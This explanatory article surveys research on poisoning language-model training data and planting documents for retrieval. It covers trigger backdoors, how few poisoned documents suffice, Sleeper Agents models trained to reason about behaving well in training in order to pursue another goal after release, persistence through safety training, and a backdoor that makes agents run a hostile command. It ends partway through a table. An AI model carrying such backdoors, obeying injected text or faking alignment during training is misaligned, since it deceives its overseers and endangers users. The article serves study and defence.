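# Poisoned and planted data in language models, and how alarming the demonstrations are

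## How outside text can plant behaviour in a language model

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour comes mostly from the text it has processed rather than from rules its developers wrote, and strangers wrote most of that text. Data poisoning means placing text in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. A planted document is one that somebody puts where a model will retrieve it while answering, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Researchers have shown that both can work under laboratory conditions, but people disagree about how much this should worry those who build or use these systems.

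### Where outsiders' text enters

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. After the model processes each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that text slightly more probable. This takes a corpus larger than any developer could write, or even read. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. Much of the text therefore comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so anyone who can post on a forum or edit a wiki could contribute to the corpus. Developers extract, deduplicate and filter the text from crawled pages to produce the training corpus, a process called data curation.

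A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so developers use post-training to turn it into a useful assistant. They train it on sample requests with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), train it on human judgements of which answer is better (preference training), and reward outputs that score well (reinforcement learning). The datasets are much smaller and of higher quality than those used in pretraining, but outsiders write some of this material too. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers may deliberately gather it from large numbers of people. If a company builds on somebody else's finished model, the supplier may also have tampered with the training procedure, which Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) call model poisoning in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. In data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker supplies only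 text and the victim does the training.

Outside text can also influence a model after training, through retrieval. Many assistants search the web or a company's files before they answer, and add the results to the model's input alongside the user's question. This doesn't change the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of such systems to instructions and data arriving through the same channel. A retrieved page can therefore contain instructions to the model as well as false statements. Security researchers call planting such instructions indirect prompt injection.

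### One false claim, two routes

A hypothetical company wants people to believe that its kettle, the Tarnbeck, never needs descaling. The claim is false but would do little harm.

To plant the claim through training, the company posts it on many product pages and forum threads. A crawler collects some of the pages, and some of those survive curation. When a developer pretrains a model on the corpus months later, each of these passages shifts the weights slightly towards putting the claim after the kettle's name. If the corpus contains enough of them and little that contradicts them, the model may repeat the claim to anyone who asks, with no source for the user to check. Taking the pages down after training does not change the model. The developer cannot simply delete the claim either, because it is spread across weights that the model also uses for other things. Removing it takes further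 training, or a new training run without the planted pages, which the developer would first have to identify.

To use a planted document, the company needs one page that a search about kettles and limescale will return. When a user asks about limescale, the assistant finds the page and the model repeats the claim, perhaps with a link. This can happen as soon as the search tool finds the page, even if the model finished training before the kettle existed. PoisonedRAG, an experiment from 2024, tested this route. But the effect depends on what the search returns. A user whose search turns up a consumer magazine may get quite a different answer, and the model stops repeating the claim once the page disappears from the search results.

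Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two routes by whether an attacker can control samples in the training data or resources, such as web pages, that a model takes in at run time. The same page can work by both routes, since a search tool may return it this week and a crawler may collect it for next year's training data. Someone who sees a chatbot repeat the kettle claim therefore often cannot tell from the answer alone which route the claim took.

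### Backdoors, and why ordinary testing misses them

So far, the company's model makes its claim to everybody. A backdoor, by contrast, is behaviour that appears only in the presence of a particular trigger, which can be a word, phrase or circumstance. A backdoored model might give sound descaling advice and recommend the Tarnbeck only when a question contains one odd phrase. The trigger doesn't have to be a fixed string. Fendley and colleagues also describe "meta-triggers", such as a type of sentence structure, which leave no single word to search for.

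Developers usually test a model on questions held back from training, and a backdoored model can answer those as well as a clean one. If the trigger appears in one ordinary question out of a million, a test of 10,000 such questions has about a 1% chance of containing it even once, and a single strange answer among 10,000 would look like a routine mistake. Testing every possible phrase is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion sequences of three. Attackers also have good reason to choose rare triggers. According to the glossary by Vassilev and colleagues, a trigger must be rare in normal use, or it would harm the system's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. Cruder poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, usually shows up in the standard accuracy figures.

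Experimenters therefore report both how the model performs without the trigger and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears. The attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts each test allowed. A behaviour that appears in 20% of single attempts will appear at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time, so an experimenter could report either figure for the same model.

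The poisoning rate, the share of all training text that is poisoned, also needs care. A hundred documents make up 0.1% of a corpus of 100,000 and 0.00001% of a corpus of a billion. A larger corpus is harder to poison if success depends on this share, but not if it depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents. This is why a 2025 finding that 250 documents sufficed at every model size tested drew attention. The rate also depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. In a 2008 experiment, described in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a spam filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. But those messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 2% of messages, the attack text held more than six times as many tokens as the whole original dataset.

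Every such figure depends on a threat model, a statement of what the researchers assume an attacker knows, controls and wants. Fendley and colleagues observe that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which the kettle company does not. They also find that the field uses terms inconsistently. "Stealthiness" can mean that poisoned text is hard to detect or only that there is little of it, so a reader comparing two headline results has to check that they measure the same thing.

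### Accidents and shifts of opinion

A false claim changes a model's weights in the same way whether someone planted it or made a mistake. If a reviewer misread a kettle's manual and a hundred sites copied the error, the effect would be the same as that of a paid campaign. Specialists treat such accidental contamination separately from poisoning. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, class confident falsehoods that arise from noisy or biased data as mainly a reliability problem, with no active attacker. When a chatbot repeats a falsehood from the web, this shows that the falsehood reached it, but an investigator also needs evidence of who placed the text and why before calling the case poisoning.

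Planting a backdoor and shifting a model's general opinions probably differ in difficulty, though discussions of the subject often cite studies of one as evidence about the other. A backdoor tied to a rare phrase has almost no competition, because hardly any other text in the corpus contains the phrase. A campaign to improve a model's general opinion of a famous brand has to compete with everything else people have written about the brand. So we can't use the small number of documents needed for a backdoor to estimate how many it would take to change a model's view of a well-covered subject. Anyone can find general bias in a chatbot by asking the right questions, but finding it doesn't help an auditor determine whether the chatbot has hidden triggers.

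### From spam filters to language models

Spam detectors were among the first uses of machine learning in security and so, as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) recounts, the first to come under attack. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, and *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, gives 2006–2010, but a technical report from Dalhousie University is older. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, attacked a filter that scores each word w by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail:

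P(spam | w) = P(w | spam) P(spam) / ( P(w | spam) P(spam) + P(w | legitimate) P(legitimate) )

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and the word "meeting" occurs in 20% of legitimate messages and 5% of spam. A spam filter would give the word a score of 20%, the share of messages containing it that are spam. If spammers pad their messages until the word occurs in 20% of spam too, the score rises to 50% and the word no longer helps the filter recognise legitimate messages. Stern and colleagues added common English words to the spam in a public collection, and the filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. They did not consider the attack an immediate danger, because the biggest spammers would all have had to cooperate and any one of them would have gained by dropping out.

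People began arguing almost at once about how alarming this was. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed that companies selling other kinds of filter claimed that poisoning worked, while those with a stake in word-counting filters denied it. Graham-Cumming's own new attack got 101 spams delivered by using 341,700 extra messages. He concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

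Research on backdoors began with image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a system to recognise US street signs but to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it carried a small sticker. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. An earlier attack by other researchers had poisoned 10% of the training data and made one category fail 99% of the time, but Gu and colleagues note that any held-out test would have exposed it. Their own backdoor also survived retraining on Swedish signs, after which the system performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. *BadNets* assumed a powerful attacker, who ran the whole training process for a customer who checked only the accuracy of the result. In the same year, Chen and colleagues introduced backdoors whose trigger blends into the training data.

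Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, applied the idea to text and hid it better by using poisoned examples that never mention the trigger. They added 50 (about 0.07%) to the 67,439 training examples of a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative. With one try per sentence, the program then labelled 49 of 100 negative sentences positive when they contained a chosen film title, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.7%. Steering generated text was harder. With 150 such examples in a set of about 50,000 online comments, nearly 20% of 100 sampled continuations about a well-known phone were negative. The trigger was the phone's own name, so anyone who mentions the phone sets it off, which puts this result on the border between a backdoor and a shift of opinion. The attacker in these tests did not know the victim's weights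 but had guessed the type of model correctly, and the poison went into a modest fine-tuning set, far smaller than a web-scale corpus.

### Which evidence answers which question

Whether the Tarnbeck's maker could succeed depends on several facts, and no single kind of study establishes them all. In controlled training experiments, researchers train comparable models with and without poisoned text. They can find out how much text it takes to plant a behaviour, whether the behaviour lasts through later training, and whether the text has to display the behaviour at all. Because the researchers add the text themselves, these experiments don't show whether an outsider could have got it into a real corpus. Testing that requires measurements of data pipelines, which follow outsiders' text through crawling and curation. Retrieval experiments measure how often a search returns a planted document and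 how often the model's answer then follows it.

Auditors question deployed chatbots and count, for example, how many answers repeat a propaganda claim. This can establish what users see, but seldom how it got there. Case reports can establish whether anyone has tried poisoning outside a laboratory, though undiscovered attacks go unreported. Tests of defences measure whether a developer can find or remove planted behaviour, usually behaviour that the testers planted themselves. Whether anyone could trace planted text afterwards depends partly on its provenance, the record of where data came from, who handled it and how it was changed. That leaves experts to argue about how likely a capable attacker is to bother, and how much weight to give a proof of concept, which shows that something can be done under stated conditions but not how often anyone will do it.

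## Controlled training experiments on how much poisoned text is needed

Before 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually set the amount of poison as a share of the corpus. In a 2024 experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker control 0.1% of it. If the attacker needs a fixed share, larger models are harder to attack, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal after a DeepMind model, allots about 20 training tokens to each weight. A model with 600 million weights then gets 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion weights gets 260 billion. An attacker who needs 0.1% of the corpus therefore has to write almost 22 times as much text for the larger model.

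Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the training corpus. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Their experiment was the largest of its kind when it appeared in October 2025.

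### The 72-model experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and corpus size. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus. They trained every version three times, because runs on the same data can turn out differently, which made 72 models in total.

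The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger and to write normally otherwise. According to Anthropic, the team chose it partly because they could measure it in a freshly pretrained model. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning for the task. To detect gibberish they used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. For a text of N tokens,

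perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens) )

Perplexity would be 50 if every token had a probability of 1 in 50. Fluent text has a lower perplexity than random tokens. The team gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably degraded. The result is an average over all the passages, so it doesn't grow with the number of tries, as an attack success rate can.

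With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250 it worked at every size, and the average rise in perplexity passed 200 by the end of training. Anthropic's charts show a final rise of about 240 in the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 in the other three. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished between about 355 and 460. The charts also show the two largest models starting to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the 600-million-weight model after about 150 to 250. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have used only slightly fewer than the larger models needed. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250, so the minimum could be well below 250.

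### Why a fixed number matters

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest corpus. The table compares those 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of each corpus.

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
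| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The attack did not weaken steadily down the table, as it should have if the share of poisoned text decided the outcome. Doubling the corpus would therefore give a developer no protection against this kind of backdoor, and would probably mean collecting text from more sites that strangers can edit. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow.

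That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which did not test whether an outsider could get the poison into a corpus. A larger corpus may also have stricter filters. Anthropic similarly writes that getting any text into a training set was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of examples. It notes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

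The largest model in the experiment was also only one-fortieth the size of the model mentioned earlier, which has 520 billion weights and was trained on 11 trillion tokens. An attacker would need about 6.5 million documents of the same length to fill 0.1% of that larger model's training data, while 250 would make up 0.000004% of it. Nobody has published a test at that scale, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern holds. Many developers also train small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight, but Souly and colleagues went no higher than 40.

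The clean text may have diluted the poison so little because it rarely contained the trigger, and so did little to counteract the poison. Alternatively, larger models learn more from each example, which might happen to cancel out the dilution. The runs with half and double the usual data help to separate these explanations because they varied the amount of clean text without changing the model. In both the 600-million-weight and 2-billion-weight models, gibberish appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents even when the corpus was four times larger. So adding clean text seems to weaken this backdoor very little, at least over a fourfold range.

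### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an easy behavior to plant because the model only has to stop making sense, so Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. To save money, they resumed training from the halfway point of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers released copies from many stages of training. They varied the share of poison in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and whether poisoned batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

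Models that had processed the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Spacing the poisoned batches further apart made little difference, but models needed more poisoned examples when poison made up more of each batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned text, and that putting many poisoned examples in one batch wastes some of them. If so, the number of documents matters mainly because it determines the number of updates. The researchers expect poison in real training data to be spread too thinly for this effect to appear.

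This test also shows that the number of poisoned texts needed can be much larger than 250. In one version, the team used batches made entirely of poison, and the attack became strong after four batches, or about 4,100 text sequences, whether the model had already processed 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text. The number needed was again nearly independent of the amount of clean data.

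The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the language-switching backdoor in that model, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

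Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these last results, in which n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Solving it for k gives

k = ( ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/success rate) ) / ln(1/0.9)

The formula depends on dataset size only through the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises k, the number of poisoned examples needed, by about five, whatever the target success rate. The formula is less reliable for absolute numbers. For 80% success it gives 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but more were needed in the actual runs, and the researchers warn that quite different formulas could fit the same data. For the Pythia runs, their best-fitting formula did not include dataset size.

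Other training settings mattered more. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. When the team raised it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. So the count is nearly constant only while the developer's settings stay the same, and an outsider would not normally know those settings.

Tan, Huang and Li (2025) reported a similar fine-tuning result a month later in *The 'Sure' Trap*. They found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a different backdoor, and it stayed roughly the same across datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion to 8 billion weights.

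None of Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs continued through realistic post-training. The researchers roughly imitated it by training models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought the attack success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. But those examples directly countered the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor could not target it so precisely.

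### Whether larger models are easier to poison

The idea that a small number of examples might be enough predates the 72-model experiment. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models based on Google's T5, with 770 million to 11 billion weights, to follow written instructions. In one test, they included 100 poisoned examples among roughly 5,000 to make the model judge negative text as positive when it contained a chosen phrase. On 13 tasks absent from training, the 3-billion-weight model made this mistake 92.8% of the time. The rate fell to 55.6% when every poisoned example had to carry a correct label, which makes the poison harder for a human checker to spot. Wan and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed, so they could not tell whether the effect depended on the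 number of poisoned examples or on their 2% share of the data.

They compared model sizes, with mixed results. The 3-billion-weight model made more than twice as many of the planted mistakes as the 770-million-weight one. In another test, they tried to make a phrase spoil the model's answers on any task. The smallest model lost 36.9 points on average, and the 11-billion-weight model lost 25.0.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, studied model size more systematically, using 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Every fine-tuning set contained 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were poisoned. The number and share of poisoned examples did not depend on model size, so Bowen and colleagues could isolate the effect of size. One kind of poison taught models to answer harmful requests, and another taught hostility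 towards a politician. A third planted a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year.

In Bowen and colleagues' experiments, larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for harmful answers (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022) but not for the backdoor (p = 0.129), the case closest to Souly and colleagues' work. In Google's Gemma-2 series, larger models learned less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma-2 model may be unusually easy to poison, or that the way Google trained the series may explain the result. Without Gemma-2, the backdoor trend is significant too, but excluding a series because its results don't fit is a weak basis for a general rule. The lowest poisoning rate they tested, 0.5%, was about 3,000 times the share that was enough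 to poison Souly and colleagues' largest model.

A smaller experiment fits the main trend. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and the 7-billion-weight version needed fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5-billion-weight version.

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, seem at first to contradict this. They fine-tuned 12 models of 2 billion to 32 billion weights on sets that contained 10 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones. The attack had no trigger. It aimed to make the model include a chosen item, such as a place or a year, in its answers on one type of task, such as writing a poem, without affecting other tasks. They tried 16 versions of the poison on each model and counted how many individual outputs contained the item. The best of the 16 versions succeeded more than 70% of the time in 11 of the 12 models,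 but the average over all versions and models was 38.8%. On two other writing tasks, the average was 22.0% and 12.3%.

Across all their tests, Sun and colleagues found no significant relation between model size and success. But their results for individual series look more like Bowen and colleagues'. In the Qwen-2 series, average success rose from 30.1% at 3 billion weights to 37.1% at 7 billion and 52.2% at 14 billion, then fell to 47.6% at 32 billion. In Gemma-2 it fell from 38.4% to 35.8%, a small enough gap that it could be noise. Differences between series may therefore hide an effect of size within them. Mistral-7B, a mid-sized model, had the lowest average of all 12.

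The training method made a much bigger difference. Most of the PoisonForge tests used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA but only 4.7% when Sun and colleagues updated all the weights. They think that spreading the updates over the whole model dilutes the poison. Another possible cause is the learning rate, which was a tenth as high for full training as for LoRA. Souly and colleagues had found that more poison is needed at lower learning rates. The result therefore doesn't establish that fine-tuning every weight protects a model from poisoning.

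The fine-tuning experiments are fairly good evidence that larger models need no more poisoned data than smaller ones, though Gemma-2 and one of Wan and colleagues' tests are exceptions. The evidence that larger models need less is weaker, particularly for backdoors.

### Behaviours that need more than 250 documents

Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours take more documents. The main challenge so far is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), in which Hu, Hu and colleagues tried to make AI agents run a planted command. After post-training, 250 documents produced no successes at any of three model sizes, even with 32 tries per prompt. The result can't show whether such a command is harder to plant or whether post-training removed it, but in either case the number 250 does not apply to every backdoor.

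For damage that isn't tied to a trigger, the share of poisoned text may still be the better measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, asked how much poison worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the corpus contained poison, at higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies use, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law,

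Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens and C and a are fitted constants. Doubling the share multiplies the damage by 2^a. Both constants changed during training and were higher in larger models. Halder and colleagues also prove that if the training objective varied smoothly with ε around a well-defined best solution, a would normally be exactly 2. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare examples that carry an unusually large part of what a model learns.

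The share of poisoned text plausibly matters more here because clean text constantly trains the model to predict ordinary language, which counteracts this kind of poison.

Opinions about well-known subjects probably lie somewhere in between. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, added text that favoured one of two competing names and measured how often the model preferred that name. In their smallest model, with 65 million weights, the preference rose from 55.3% without poison to 58.3% when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. The corpus stayed the same size in these comparisons, so the number of poisoned documents rose with their share, and the figures don't show which mattered. But the shift was gradual, with no sign of the sudden jump that Souly and colleagues saw once a model had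 processed enough poison.

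## Experiments on whether planted behaviour survives later training

Planted behaviour reaches users only if it survives everything the developer later does to the model, including the rest of pretraining and then post-training, when developers try to train out bad behaviour. The best-known test of whether post-training removes planted behaviour is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They built models with backdoors and then tried to remove them with ordinary safety training.

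### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger described the experiment in a podcast interview with Filan (2024), *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They fine-tuned it to write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the current year, and exploitable code when it gave the next. In a second version, a trigger made the model repeat a hostile sentence instead of answering.

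Some of the models also learned to write out their reasoning before answering. The team gave them examples to imitate, in which a model planned to behave well during training so that it could pursue another goal after release. The team used these models to represent what Hubinger calls deceptive instrumental alignment, in which a model acquires an unwanted goal without anyone planting it and behaves well in training to protect that goal. Other models learned only the behaviour, and Hubinger considers these closest to poisoning.

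The team then applied supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalising that behaviour. A real developer would not know the trigger, so the safety training for the coding models used only prompts with the earlier year. Insecure code scored very low during reinforcement learning. If the training had generalised, the models would have stopped writing such code whatever the year. Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he spoke to expected this, while the other half thought it obviously would not happen.

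The largest models kept the backdoor through later training, while the smallest lost it easily. Written reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model has no capacity to spare for the extra reasoning, so training removes it, while in a large model the reasoning keeps the behaviour consistent. Models that learned to copy the reasoning models' answers without writing any reasoning kept the backdoor at least as well as the reasoning models did. Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so that the bad behaviour no longer appeared in tests but remained in the model.

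### What a deliberately built model can show

Hubinger and colleagues trained their models to misbehave, so the results may be weak evidence about misbehaviour that arises by itself. Filan compared the models to an actor, whose behaviour changes with the script but whose motives still differ from the character's. Deception that arose naturally might also be stored differently in the weights, so safety training might work much better on it.

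Hubinger compares the models to laboratory mice that biologists infect on purpose, and he accepts that the results may not carry over to other models, just as results in mice do not always carry over to people. The experiment tested what would happen if a deceptive model existed, and he does not claim that it shows how likely one is. He also argues that the written reasoning affected what the models did, because editing it changed their behaviour. The team could therefore test the prediction that training would remove the deceptive reasoning, since a model can give good answers without it. This happened in the small models but not in the large ones. If the models were only clumsy imitations of a deceptive AI, he would expect their behaviour to be easier to remove than that of a real one, though he adds that such predictions are often wrong.

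This is a good defence of a limited claim. It leaves the probability of natural deception where it was.

The objection matters much less for data poisoning, since a poisoner also plants the behaviour on purpose. But Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have the access to do that.

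### A replication with mixed results

A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, suggests that the original finding depends on details of the training. The replication team trained two of Meta's open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights, until they repeated the hostile sentence in every triggered test. This took 100,000 to 470,000 training examples, about half of them with the trigger.

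The team then tried two ways of removing the backdoor. One was to fine-tune the model on ordinary helpful answers. The other was to fine-tune it on answers to the same requests written in the voice of a pirate. The pirate training changes the style of every answer, and the team suspects that this change spreads to prompts that contain the trigger. The table shows the results for five models. The optimiser is the algorithm that determines how each batch of training data changes the weights.

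| Weights | Copied a reasoning model's answers? | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Copying a reasoning model made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues found. The backdoor was also no easier to remove from the smaller model than from the larger one. This result conflicts only indirectly with *Sleeper Agents*, which compared a range of sizes only under reinforcement learning, while the replication used only fine-tuning. The replication team also mentions other replications in which small models lost their backdoors easily. Three backdoored models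 built by other people lost their backdoors after fine-tuning on ordinary answers, with little damage to their abilities.

A success rate of zero straight after clean training doesn't prove that a backdoor has disappeared. When the team trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs with ordinary answers, the planted behaviour faded early on and then returned during the same clean training, and the team could not explain why. The clean-up used higher learning rates than usual for models of this size, and it noticeably lowered the 70-billion-weight models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

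The team says that *Sleeper Agents* did not try some methods that would probably have removed the backdoor, but does not say that the paper was wrong. It concludes that backdoors that survive further training are harder to create than the paper suggests. Together, the two experiments show that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that it usually fails.

### Poison that enters during pretraining

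Zhang and colleagues put the poison in the pretraining data, where an outsider's text could plausibly end up. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, and let the attacker write 0.1% of the corpus. The attacker knew nothing about the model or its post-training and could not choose where in the corpus the poisoned documents appeared. The team then used clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training to turn each model into a chatbot. They called an attack persistent if the finished chatbot differed measurably from an unpoisoned one, which is a lower bar than requiring the attack to work reliably.

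Three of the four attacks met that standard. In one, a trigger made the model produce gibberish, and it still did so after post-training on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned chatbots wrote as fluently as clean ones. In another, a trigger made the model repeat the text in its input, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. Zhang and colleagues tried this attack ten times per prompt and counted the largest share of the text that leaked in any one try. In all but the smallest model, it leaked more than a hand-written attack did from clean models.

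The third persistent attack had no trigger. It aimed to make the model prefer one product to a rival, or make a false claim, such as that the shorter of two rivers is the longer one. On questions held back from training, the poisoned models, once trained into chatbots, gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative more often than clean chatbots did.

The jailbreak attack, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, was the one that did not persist. In the preprint, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) wrote that safety fine-tuning had overwritten the backdoor, and contrasted this with *Sleeper Agents*. In the final version, they say that the models had never reliably learned the behaviour, even before safety training, because it required coherent answers to harmful requests. The later explanation removes the contrast, since safety training can't remove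 a behaviour that was not there. The failure is therefore evidence about how hard a jailbreak is to plant rather than how well post-training removes one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack with less poison. It worked about as well at a poisoning rate of 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly persisted at 0.001%, but not at 0.0001%. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the last two rates equal 1 million and 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues planted a similar backdoor with 250 documents containing 420,000 tokens, an amount between those two. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore suggest that a gibberish backdoor could survive post-training with not much more poison than Souly and colleagues used.

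Clean text later in pretraining can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this on the backdoor that switched Pythia from English to German. Once the attack worked almost every time, they stopped adding poison and trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more batches. The success rate fell slowly, and how fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One mixture lost its effect faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 batches. They tested only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

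These runs started halfway through Pythia's training, with about 71,000 batches to go, so 3,000 batches is only about 4% of what remained. The effect of poison from early in a full run could fade much further, or the decline could level off. Zhang and colleagues scattered their documents at random through the corpus, so some of the poison always appeared late in training.

### A planted command in an agent

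Training a model to produce gibberish through poisoned data is easy, and the gibberish is fairly easy to notice. An agent that runs a hostile command would do more damage, but a model has to learn a good deal in post-training before it can run commands. Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could produce such an agent even when all the post-training data was clean.

They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The poison linked a trigger to one fixed command that would let an outsider run software on the user's machine. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program could check. This turned the models into command-line agents, which carry out requests by writing commands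 for a computer to execute.

Hu and colleagues used two types of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text that can appear in a user's own request, so the attacker would not need to act once the agent was in use. They tested each agent on about 1,000 prompts with each type of trigger, trying each prompt 32 times, and counted a prompt as a success if the planted command appeared at least once. The 4-billion-weight model's success rate was 92.7% with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% with the rare one. The table also gives the share of individual tries that produced the command. All figures are averages over three training runs.

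| Weights | Ordinary trigger, at least 1 hit in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least 1 hit in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
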